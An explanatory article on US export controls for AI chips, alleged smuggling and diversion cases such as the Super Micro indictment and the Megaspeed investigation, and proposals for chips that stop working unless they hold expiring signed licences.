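# Stolen and smuggled AI chips: whether expiring licences could make them useless

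## Advanced chips, export controls and the two kinds of licence

Offline licensing is a proposed safeguard for the processors that train and run advanced artificial intelligence. A chip with this feature would stop working unless it held a current digital licence, so a regulator could disable a stolen or smuggled chip by refusing to issue it new ones. Since 2022 the United States has restricted which countries and companies may buy the most powerful AI chips, but some still reach barred buyers through theft, resale, and front companies that pose as the final customer. These are all forms of diversion, the movement of a chip to an owner or place that its seller or government did not authorise. As of 4 December 2026, no AI chip was known to have offline licensing built in. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that Congress was close to passing a different remedy, which would require exported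 chips to carry some means of tracking.

### What the chips do, and how to count them

An AI accelerator is a chip that specialises in multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, with many of these operations running in parallel. Most accelerators are descended from the graphics processor, or GPU, and Nvidia sells most accelerators. Its recent generations are, in order, Hopper (which includes the H100, the H200 and the cut-down H20), Blackwell and Rubin. An AI model is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them in small steps using a vast body of text and other data. Frontier models are the most capable models at any given time and take the most training.

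A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and a large run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, one H100 would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or nearly 8,000 years, to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, the size above which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report to the government. Thirty thousand H100s would need a little over three months.

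Training takes this many chips partly for speed and partly for memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters typically needs 16 bytes per parameter during training, or about 16,000 gigabytes, so just holding the model would take about 200 chips. Each chip works on its own share and has to exchange results with the others at every step, so the links between chips matter almost as much as the chips. A thousand smuggled chips scattered among fifty owners are therefore much less useful for training than a thousand in one building.

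To add up mixed stocks of hardware, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, units of computing capacity equal to one H100. Jennifer Tang and Gabrielle Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, estimate in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that the H20 has about one-sixth the power of the H200. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but does arithmetic at the same rate, so an H20 counts for roughly a sixth of an H100-equivalent. The unit is convenient but crude, because it leaves out memory and the links between chips, both of which American regulators have had to return to.

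### The US rules on chip sales, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes these rules. On 7 October 2022 it released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which required an export licence for advanced AI chips bound for China. BIS explained its reasoning again a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), saying that models trained on such chips could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

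The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both fast arithmetic and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose slower links put them outside the rule. On 17 October 2023 BIS removed link speed as a criterion to cover such chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, the new rule requires an export licence for a chip if its "total processing performance" reaches 4,800, or if it reaches 1,600 and the chip also has a high enough performance density, meaning performance per unit of silicon area. Total processing performance is roughly trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, which gives an H100 a score of about 16,000. The density test was meant to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power from many smaller chips.

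*BIS updated public information page on export controls imposed on advanced computing* (2022), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later extended to cover the 2023 rules, describes two measures against diversion. BIS added licence requirements for more than 40 further countries that presented a heightened risk of diversion to China. It also required an export licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, to stop them from buying through foreign subsidiaries.

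Nvidia then designed the H20, which had fast memory but did arithmetic slowly enough to fall below the new thresholds. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company that the H20, and any chip that matched its memory or link speeds, also needed an export licence. On 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. The government said it was worried that the chips might be used in, or diverted to, a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia (2025) warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. By August the administration planned instead to let approved Chinese buyers have the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, though it had not yet put the arrangement into a rule when Fortune (2025) reported on it. Between January and May 2025 BIS had also issued and rescinded a much broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Framework. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026), by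 the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that BIS announced guidance on diversion tactics alongside the rescission.

In December 2025 President Trump said that he would allow sales of some more powerful chips to approved customers in China. The legal form followed on 15 January 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify; Blackwell chips do not. The conditions are elaborate:

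- shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory has to test the chips, or a sample of each batch, on US soil;
- the buyer has to screen its own customers, so that barred parties do not use the chips over the internet;
- the applicant has to name remote users from China and seven other jurisdictions.

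Routing the chips through America also exposes them to a 25 per cent tariff. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. They doubt that anyone can check whether buyers comply with the conditions, because a buyer can redirect chips after import and hide the real owner behind a shell company, in a country where American officials have little reach. The rule gives BIS no way to stop a delivered chip from running.

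On 24 February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold a single H200 to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Sales came later, and in the quarter that ended on 25 October Nvidia took $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper products in China, about 2 per cent of its revenue. On 17 November Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told analysts that "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China". She gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. But the Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* noted that the announcement came a day after the Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies.

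Kress's wording was broader than the halt in H200 sales that press accounts often described, and Nvidia did not disclose how much of the $2.4 billion came from the H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had not said whether the halt was permanent. Drawing on Reuters, it also reports that about 600,000 H200s are in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Beijing also restricts these imports to push its companies towards domestic processors, so American approval alone has never been enough to put a chip in a Chinese data centre.

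### Export licences and chip licences

When Kress spoke of "licensed" products, she meant products with an export licence, which is a government's legal permission to ship a controlled product to a given buyer or country. The licence binds people and companies, and an exporter who ships without one or breaks its conditions risks fines, prison and the loss of future export licences. It has no effect on how the chip works, so a smuggled chip runs as well as one shipped legally. If BIS revoked an export licence a month after delivery, the seller could ship no more chips under it, but the chips already delivered would keep working.

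A chip licence is a small signed file that lets one particular chip do a set amount of work. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, briefly describes the idea in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). The chip would use up its licence as it performs operations, then slow down or turn off once it has done the authorised work. The licensing authority is whoever must sign a chip licence to make it valid, which might be the manufacturer, a government agency, or several parties who have to sign together.

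A chip can have either kind of licence without the other. Nvidia's H200s went to China with export licences but no chip licences. Under offline licensing, a smuggler could ship a chip without an export licence, and its new owner could still run it until the chip licence it already had ran out.

That remainder distinguishes withheld renewal from a remote off switch, though public debate tends to confuse the two. A remote off switch disables a chip when a command reaches it, so an owner may be able to block it by unplugging the network cable or filtering the traffic. With withheld renewal, the licensing authority declines to issue the next chip licence, and the chip stops when the current one runs out, whether or not it has a network connection. The drawback is delay, because a chip with three months of authorised work left can still do all of it.

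If the operator of a remote off switch goes bankrupt or loses its servers, every chip keeps running, whereas the same failure at a licensing authority eventually stops every chip, including those of honest customers. Nvidia already has software that can report which country certain chips are in. According to Tang and Tran, the company stresses that this software is not a remote "kill switch" and cannot disable a chip. The software is not offline licensing either, because a chip whose owner never runs it computes just as fast.

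### The security parts

A chip licence depends on the chip being able to detect fake licences and stop running when it has no valid one. Several established computer security techniques help with this, and each blocks a different way for an uncooperative owner to evade the licence.

A digital signature prevents the owner from forging a chip licence. The signature is a number that the licensing authority computes from the licence file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can produce it without the secret key, and changing a single character of the file makes the check fail. The owner could still copy a genuine chip licence from another machine, so each chip also needs a device identity, which is a secret key set during manufacture that no other chip shares. The authority can then issue a licence for one chip, and all others will reject it.

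The owner might instead attack the part that checks the licence. This is usually firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip, and modified firmware could skip the check. The standard defence is secure boot. When the power comes on, a small piece of code fixed in the silicon verifies the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, and the chip will not start if the signature is wrong. Secure boot alone would still accept older firmware, which also has a genuine signature and may have a flaw that the manufacturer has since repaired. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only go up. Each important update advances the counter, and the chip will not run any version with a lower number.

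Protected memory is storage that the chip's security circuits can use but the owner's software cannot read or rewrite. It must hold the secret key and the record of how much authorised work the chip has done. An owner who could reset that record to zero could keep using the chip indefinitely on a single chip licence.

Attestation, the last of these parts, lets someone at a distance check a chip's identity and firmware. The chip signs a statement of both with its secret key. The statement usually includes a fresh random number from whoever requested it, so that an old statement cannot be reused. A licensing authority could ask for an attestation before each renewal and refuse chips whose firmware is out of date.

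Similar security features are already in commercial use. Apple's phones use a security module that admits only legitimate firmware, and Google remotely verifies that chips in its data centres are uncompromised. CNAS says that the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already have many of the necessary features. But most of these products protect an owner from outsiders, whereas offline licensing must resist an owner who has the chip in hand and as much time as he likes to attack it. CNAS acknowledges that commercial mechanisms do not typically aim to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access.

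People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Advocates of expiring chip licences want a diverted chip to become useless without anyone having to find or reach it. Others would settle for location verification, which checks which country or site a chip is in, usually by timing a signed reply, and would leave the rest to inspectors, customs officers and prosecutors. A third camp opposes building any means of disablement into chips, because error, attack or a change of policy could also disable legitimate users' chips, such as a hospital's. Much of the disagreement is over three questions. Are enough diverted chips held in few enough hands to train a frontier model, or does the threat lie elsewhere? How soon does withholding a licence stop a chip, given that the authority must first learn of the diversion and the chip must then use up the work it has left? And can an owner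 escape the restriction altogether by tampering with the chip, its firmware or its surroundings?

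## How chips are stolen, smuggled and resold

Most of the AI chips that prosecutors say reached barred buyers in China were first sold in the ordinary way, to a buyer who ordered them, paid and took delivery. They were diverted later, in parts of the supply chain that the chipmaker does not control and often knows little about.

Nvidia designs its chips but has no factories, so TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the silicon. Server builders such as Super Micro Computer, of San Jose, California, then install the finished chips, typically eight to a server. Some servers go straight to a data centre, and others pass through distributors and resellers. Many smuggling networks exploit the complexity of this chain, as Jacobs writes in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*.

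Each time a chip is sold, its earlier sellers know less about where it will end up. Nvidia knows which server builder bought it. The builder knows the customer named on the order, but if that customer is a distributor, the builder may have to rely on the distributor to say who the next buyer is.

A chip can leave the authorised chain at several points. Thieves can take it from a warehouse or a lorry. A reseller can pass it to someone other than the customer named in the paperwork, and a buyer can accept delivery in one country and ship it to another. A data centre operator can remove working servers and sell them. An owner who upgrades to a newer generation may sell the old machines to a dealer, who may know nothing about the conditions of the original sale. According to Jacobs, Nvidia argues that diverted servers often do not last long because they get no official support or software updates.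 The lack of support makes the servers harder to keep running but does not disable them.

### Theft, front companies, re-export and real cloud companies

Some graphics processors are stolen outright. In October 2021, for example, thieves took a shipment of gaming cards from a lorry in California. The manufacturer, EVGA, soon announced the loss and said it would not register the missing cards or honour their warranties. Those were consumer products, and no publicly known theft of AI servers comes near the size of the smuggling cases below. A theft that large would be difficult. If a server with eight top-end chips costs an illustrative $400,000, fifty of them in a lorry would be worth $20 million. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that servers worth 25 times as much went to China in a few weeks.

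A front company, by contrast, buys the servers, so no supplier is missing any, but it lies about who will use them.

Re-export through a third country means shipping the hardware first to a place where the seller can send it with few questions, and then on to China. Front companies are often based in such countries, so one case may involve both methods. The methods are still distinct, because an honest distributor may sell to a customer who re-exports the hardware without telling the distributor, and a front company may operate inside the United States.

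A real cloud company is harder to judge from outside because it has data centres, staff, paying customers and good reasons to buy thousands of chips. It might move some of its servers to China, or keep them where they are and let Chinese customers use them over the internet. Only moving them is diversion in the sense used here, because remote use does not change a chip's owner or location. American rules also restrict some remote use.

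### The Super Micro case

In the best-documented case, American prosecutors allege that the buyer of about $2.5 billion worth of servers was not their real user. They filed the indictment in federal court in Manhattan on 17 March 2026, and it became public two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The fullest official account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, but all its claims about the scheme are allegations.

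The indictment names three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro and was a senior vice-president and board member. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor, whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". They charged each man with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the government. The first charge carries up to 20 years in prison and each of the others up to five.

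Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro. The company said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies and evaded its controls. It put the two employees on leave and ended its relationship with Sun.

The scheme began around October 2023, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, which draws on the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went to China. The restricted chips in the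 case include Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell-generation B200.

Super Micro had to approve these orders internally. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the defendants and Company-1's executives produced false records naming Company-1 as the end user to get the orders approved. If the allegation is true, a senior Super Micro executive was helping to deceive Super Micro's own compliance staff.

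Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* identifies the intermediary as a company based in Thailand and the recipient as Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Alibaba denies receiving the banned hardware, and the Justice Department named neither company in its announcement.

By 2024 Company-1 had become one of Super Micro's biggest buyers, and it brought in $99.7 million in the fourth quarter of Super Micro's financial year, according to ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA*, a Russian trade report that cites the indictment. Company-1's purchases over 2024 and 2025 came to about $2.5 billion.

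The $2.5 billion is the value of what Company-1 bought, though press accounts often give it as the value of what was smuggled. The firmer figure for diversion comes from prosecutors, who allege that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They say "massive quantities" went over the life of the scheme but give no total. At an illustrative $400,000 per eight-chip server, $510 million would buy about 1,275 servers, or some 10,000 chips, and $2.5 billion would buy around 6,250 servers, or 50,000 chips. The true number of diverted chips probably lies between the two.

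In August 2025, Super Micro audited a company that claimed to hold thousands of servers. The servers had already gone to China, so the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with dummies, which were non-working physical replicas. The U.S. Department of Justice says they staged thousands of dummies over the course of the scheme.

Some of the dummies were later used in a Commerce Department inspection. Beforehand, Sun and a broker allegedly unpacked the replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras in the warehouse recorded them doing this. The Indian Express dates the staging to December 2025 and adds that, according to the indictment, Sun made false statements to a Commerce Department officer.

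These inspections relied on counting boxes and checking their labels, which can be moved from one machine to another. A chip's device identity should be impossible to transfer, so an inspector who requested a signed attestation from each server would have received none from a replica. The public account of the case does not mention any such test.

### What the courts have decided

By 4 December 2026, one defendant had pleaded guilty and there was no known verdict. Sun entered the guilty plea in Manhattan on 8 October. The Indian Express, citing a federal court filing, reports that it covered the three conspiracy counts in the original indictment and a fourth count of conspiracy to obstruct justice. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors. According to Tom's Hardware, the details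 of any promise to cooperate remain undisclosed, and Sun is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027.

Sun has pleaded guilty to his part, which in American law has the force of a conviction, but only for him. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, is free on a $5 million bond and has left Super Micro's board. Chang has not appeared in court, and the American authorities regard him as a fugitive. In mid-November Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as not established in court, which is accurate for Liaw and Chang but not for Sun.

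Liaw's trial was due to start on 2 November. Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that it has been postponed to March 2027, but this is unconfirmed. According to Patel, Liaw's lawyer had disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might be material to Liaw's defence. Until a trial, nobody outside the investigation can test the $510 million figure or learn exactly where the servers went. In August, Super Micro repeated its position that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

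### Other prosecutions

The Justice Department had announced an earlier case, Operation Gatekeeper, in December 2025. It concerned exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. A Houston company and its owner had already pleaded guilty in October 2025. Prosecutors also charged two other men, alleging that their network bought chips through straw purchasers and relabelled them with a false company name in American warehouses, before the chips reached any third country. The authorities seized some of the hardware, so the $160 million figure does not show how much reached China.

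Taiwan's prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over an order of 130 servers with B300 chips, a later version of Blackwell. The defendants included employees of Nvidia and Super Micro, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*. Two Super Micro employees face charges of breach of trust and document forgery. The buyer was supposed to install the servers in a facility in Taiwan, but more than half allegedly went to Chinese customers, some directly and others through Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong. At eight chips to a server, the order would come to 1,040 chips, of which at least 528 allegedly left Taiwan.

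Super Micro says its cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities led them to seize 50 servers, ServerNews reports. Someone had obtained these by deception after Super Micro sold them to an authorised reseller. If they were part of the 130, up to 80 escaped seizure, which would fit the prosecutors' "more than half". By June, two months before the charges, Taiwan had detained four people who worked for the company. This case was probably discovered quickly compared with others of its kind, since the B300 only went on sale in the second half of 2025.

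In early October 2026, American prosecutors charged a Californian technology executive in the Earthmade case, which involves AI servers worth about $300 million. Constantin reports that they accuse him of sending the servers to China. By value, the case would rank between Operation Gatekeeper and the Super Micro indictment ($510 million).

Other American cases are smaller or concern hardware that may never have left the country. Prosecutors in Florida charged two American citizens and two Chinese nationals with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that three defendants sought chips worth millions of dollars from a California hardware company,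 to be shipped to China through Thailand. Adding up such cases could overstate how many chips were smuggled, because a conspiracy charge can rest on an order that the seller never filled.

Singapore can prosecute buyers for lying to a supplier about moving American chips on to China, but not for the move itself, because it does not enforce other countries' export controls. Between February 2025 and July 2026 it charged four people and four companies with offences that include fraud by false representation in the purchase of servers, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Those offences carry up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as the American export charge. To prove them, however, a prosecutor must show that a particular statement was false when the buyer made it, and the evidence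 may be in another country.

### Megaspeed

This difficulty has complicated the investigation of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that runs data centres and sells computing over the internet. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* reports that Megaspeed bought Nvidia processors on a large scale and that Nvidia listed it as an official cloud partner. American investigators want to know whether Megaspeed helped Chinese companies obtain restricted chips, though nobody suggests that it existed only to order them.

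Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with American export restrictions, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. American authorities have disclosed no charges against it.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in 2024 after identifying suspicious activity. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* describes what followed, citing a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American officials visited Megaspeed with the Singapore police and interviewed its then chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal part of the investigation.

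Singapore had begun its own inquiry into the company in February 2025, and its ministry says it did not know the Americans were also looking at the company until the visit on 24 June. The visit was a voluntary post-shipment verification, in which officials check after delivery that goods are where the exporter said they would be.

According to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, companies under investigation had bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia without the servers entering the Singapore market. The police wanted to find out whether the servers had then gone from Malaysia to somewhere else, contrary to the declarations. They could not determine this from records in Singapore, so they asked the United States and other governments for help.

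They also wanted information from Super Micro, and the ministry complains that the company's cooperation was limited. Super Micro replies that it has engaged with every request from Singapore and that Megaspeed was never its customer, The Straits Times reports. The two accounts may be compatible on the servers, since Megaspeed could have received Super Micro machines through another buyer.

In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role in Megaspeed. Singapore gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning. It is still investigating the company and six other people, but none of the six has been in the country since the investigation began.

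On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, citing a risk of diversion, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. American suppliers need an export licence to sell controlled goods to listed companies, which the government refuses by default. A listing is a trade measure and does not prove a crime, as Fakti.bg notes. Alibaba owns one of the six related companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions. It calls Apex's inclusion a mistake and says that Apex never diverted restricted chips.

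The American government had its first suspicions in 2024, Nvidia stopped selling in June 2025, and the listing came 17 months after that. None of these steps affected the chips that Megaspeed already had. Singapore's statement does not give the number of servers that may have left Malaysia, and in late November Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that his government still lacked full information on where the chips had ended up. If the servers stayed in Malaysia and Chinese customers only used them remotely, the case would not involve diversion.

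### How long concealment lasted, and what ended it

The Super Micro scheme allegedly began in October 2023, about 26 months before the Commerce Department inspected the dummies and 29 months before prosecutors filed charges. For the servers that allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025, the gaps are about seven and ten months. These are upper limits on the detection delay, because investigators may have known much earlier and kept quiet while they gathered evidence. The Justice Department did not say in its announcement when or why investigators first suspected the scheme. Prosecutors cite camera footage and encrypted messages to show how the scheme worked, but this evidence doesn't reveal how investigators discovered it.

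Megaspeed shows a different kind of delay, which depends on how much proof an authority needs before it treats a diversion as established. The Commerce Department had suspicions in 2024, but two years later neither government had publicly established that any server went to China. Nvidia needed little proof to stop selling, since a company can turn away a customer on suspicion, but a criminal court needs much more.

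Inspections have a discouraging record. In the Super Micro case, the seller's auditors and visiting government officials were both shown replicas, according to the indictment. Megaspeed's chief executive was present for the check on the company, which did not establish where the servers were. According to Super Micro, Taiwan's investigators did better, with help from the seller and while they could still reach some of the servers.

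The evidence is also biased, because court records and news reports cover only schemes that were discovered. The typical delay for all diverted chips could be longer than these cases suggest, or endless if most diversions are never discovered. Analysts' estimates of the total number of diverted chips differ widely.

The effectiveness of offline licensing depends largely on who knows that a chip is missing and whether they want to report it. The owner of a stolen server will want to report the theft to claim the insurance money and perhaps recover the machine. He can look up the serial numbers, and he loses nothing if the licensing authority refuses to renew the chip licences.

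A front company is the registered owner, has paid its bills, and would apply for each renewal on time with its papers in order. If the authority checked those papers against the seller's records, it might find the same false end user in both, as allegedly happened at Super Micro. The front company could then send the new licence files to China much more easily than it had sent the servers.

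## The case for licences that expire

A front company might get round the scheme by emailing licence files to China, but supporters of offline licensing argue that it would have to keep applying for them under false pretences for as long as its customer wanted to use the chips. Today a front company has to fool its supplier until delivery, and perhaps an inspector afterwards. Once the chips are in China, nothing that investigators discover will stop them working. If every chip needed a new licence each week or month, the deception would have to last for years. When it failed, every chip that the licensing authority could link to the company would stop working as its current licence expired.

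Two think tanks, CNAS and RAND, published versions of this proposal in January 2024. CNAS's was *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. RAND's was a report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues that surveyed several ways of building rules into chips. Later that year, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) turned the idea into a specific design. CNAS calls the files "operating licenses" and RAND uses the term "offline licensing", but the mechanism is much the same.

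### Why diversion might stop paying

The buyer of a smuggled server is paying for several years of computing. If the server may stop working next week, and only the authorised owner can restart it, the buyer should offer much less. Smugglers would then run the same risk of prison for a smaller profit.

CNAS argues that export controls must cover many countries to be effective, which costs American firms sales and encourages foreign customers to find other suppliers, and that smuggling happens anyway. It argues that restrictions in the chip itself would let the government target particular users and uses. A security module would tie the chip's operation to a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, much as a company renews a software licence. Either could refuse to renew the key if it learned that the owner had acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement, or if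 the user refused a legally required check.

Petrie expects stolen chips to stop working fairly soon, while smuggled chips would need a steady supply of false applications to keep running. If a random inspection found that some chips were missing, the regulator could stop issuing licences for them. In the Super Micro case, according to the indictment, the servers had already gone when the company's auditors came, so spotting the dummies could only have prevented further sales. With offline licensing, the regulator would have needed only the missing servers' serial numbers to cut off the machines in China too. When Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, the regulator could also have stopped renewing licences for the chips Megaspeed already had, though it would have been acting on suspicion alone.

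The authority can also ask for evidence at each renewal. Petrie suggests that the application could cover the chips' owner, purpose and location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes making renewal depend on a chip's reports of its activity or location. An attestation would expose a warehouse of replicas but not a front company that was still in touch with its customer, because the customer could have the real chip in China sign the attestation and then send it back. To catch the front company, the authority would need evidence of where the chip was when it signed.

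CNAS says that on-chip mechanisms such as expiring licences would also need a way to track who owns data centre chips, and some inspections to check that owners have not tampered with them. Licences would make tracking and inspections more useful, because a buyer could still lose the use of the chips if a violation were found two years after the sale.

Chipmakers would have to build all this, and the main incentive on offer is access to markets. CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department promise to relax export controls, or not extend them, for chips with specified security features. Petrie also thinks that Nvidia and others might cooperate if doing so let them sell to customers they would otherwise have to turn away. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They think governments might need extremely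 high confidence in such mechanisms before rolling back existing controls, and they consider it more feasible that the mechanisms would spare further countries from new controls. The incentive has since weakened, because BIS opened the Chinese market to the H200 in January 2026 without requiring chip licences, so Nvidia gained access without building any such mechanism.

### Petrie's design, step by step

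Petrie's chip licence is a small file that contains the identity of one chip, a licence number and the amount of work the chip is allowed to do. The regulator signs the file with its secret key. The matching public key is in the chip's firmware, which the manufacturer signs, so the chip will fail secure boot if its owner substitutes another key.

Once the firmware has passed that check, the chip goes through the following steps:

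1. It searches its memory for a chip licence. The owner can ideally load several in advance, so that the chip moves from one to the next without a break.
2. It checks that the device identity in the file matches its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible figure, and that the signature is genuine. (A negative allowance, for instance, might never count down to zero.)
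3. If no file passes, the chip sends an error message asking for a licence and refuses to do any computation.
4. If a file passes, the chip writes the licence number into protected memory and adds the allowance to its meter. The owner can then use the chip normally.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first step.

In Petrie's example, the licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which are ticks of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. At about 1.7 gigahertz, a realistic speed for an H100, the clock ticks 1.7 billion times a second, so the licence lasts roughly 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days.

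The 10^26 FLOP training run described earlier would take 30,000 H100s a little over three months. Each chip would use up 14 licences and start on a 15th, so the regulator would have to issue more than 400,000 licences. Petrie expects owners to automate most of the work. An owner would collect the device identities and send them to the regulator, by email if necessary, and the regulator would sign the licences. The chipmaker could then distribute them from its existing servers. The chips don't need a network connection, because a technician can bring the licences in on a drive.

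The signature stops an owner from forging a licence, and the device identity stops him from using one licence on many chips. Without a number as well, he could reload the same licence onto the right chip every time the meter reached zero, and so use a one-week licence indefinitely.

The numbering also saves space. Because the chip accepts only numbers higher than the last one it used, it has to store only that number instead of a list of every licence it has had. But licences have to be loaded in order. If a technician loaded number 8 before number 7, the chip would reject number 7.

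The chip must also record the number before it starts work. If it waited until the allowance had run out, an owner could cut the power a minute before the end, restart the machine and use the same licence again. But recording the number first means that honest owners lose unused time when the power goes off, because the meter is wiped and the chip will not accept the same licence twice. A server that restarts one day into a 6.8-day licence loses the other 5.8 days. Petrie accepts this loss in his minimal design. To save the unused allowance safely, the chip would need protected memory that it could rewrite constantly and that nobody outside could alter.

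Some chips may have no suitable protected memory, and for them Petrie offers a different procedure. Every time such a chip starts, it produces a request containing random data, which the owner forwards to the regulator. If the chip already has approval, the regulator can sign the request immediately and send it back. The chip then works for a set number of operations before it has to make another request. A saved reply won't work after a restart, because the chip will have generated new random data that the old signature doesn't match, so the chip doesn't need to record which licences it has used. But the owner has to contact the regulator after every restart, whereas in the main design he can keep a few spare licences on the machine.

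### What the meter should count

Petrie chose clock cycles largely because they are simple. Every AI chip can count them, and they correspond closely to the time a chip spends in use, which is easy to write regulations about. A chip probably has several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering with one. He also wanted only to enable or disable the whole chip, so the meter did not have to distinguish between kinds of work.

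A licence measured in cycles runs out only with use, so an unused one stays valid indefinitely. Petrie's remedy is for the regulator to ask for an attestation that the chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more. A licence measured in elapsed time would end on a known date regardless of use, which makes it easier to predict when a diverted chip will stop working. But the chip would need a protected clock that the owner could not set back, and a protected power source to keep the clock running while the machine was switched off. If the chip counted only the hours when it had power, the owner could stop the count by unplugging it, and the measure would be nearly the same as cycles.

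FLOP come closest to what regulators want to know about training, since they measure the size of a run. A FLOP allowance would have to be a much larger number than a cycle allowance, because an H100 at full speed could perform nearly 6 × 10^20 FLOP in 10^15 clock cycles. It would use up an allowance of 10^15 FLOP in about a second. A FLOP allowance would also last an inefficient user longer, because a chip that spends half its time waiting for data from other chips still uses up cycles but does fewer operations.

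Measuring a chip's work properly is difficult. O'Gara and colleagues reproduce a list from the RAND report that matches parts of a chip to the work they do. Floating-point units, which handle numbers with fractional parts, do high-accuracy matrix multiplication, and integer units do a faster kind. A meter on the floating-point units alone would miss any model that ran on the integer units. The list also includes data sent to memory, data sent between chips, and electricity. According to Petrie, the RAND report noted that comparing several readings would make a meter harder to tamper with. O'Gara and colleagues add that several meters would give regulators flexibility if the main inputs to AI development changed.

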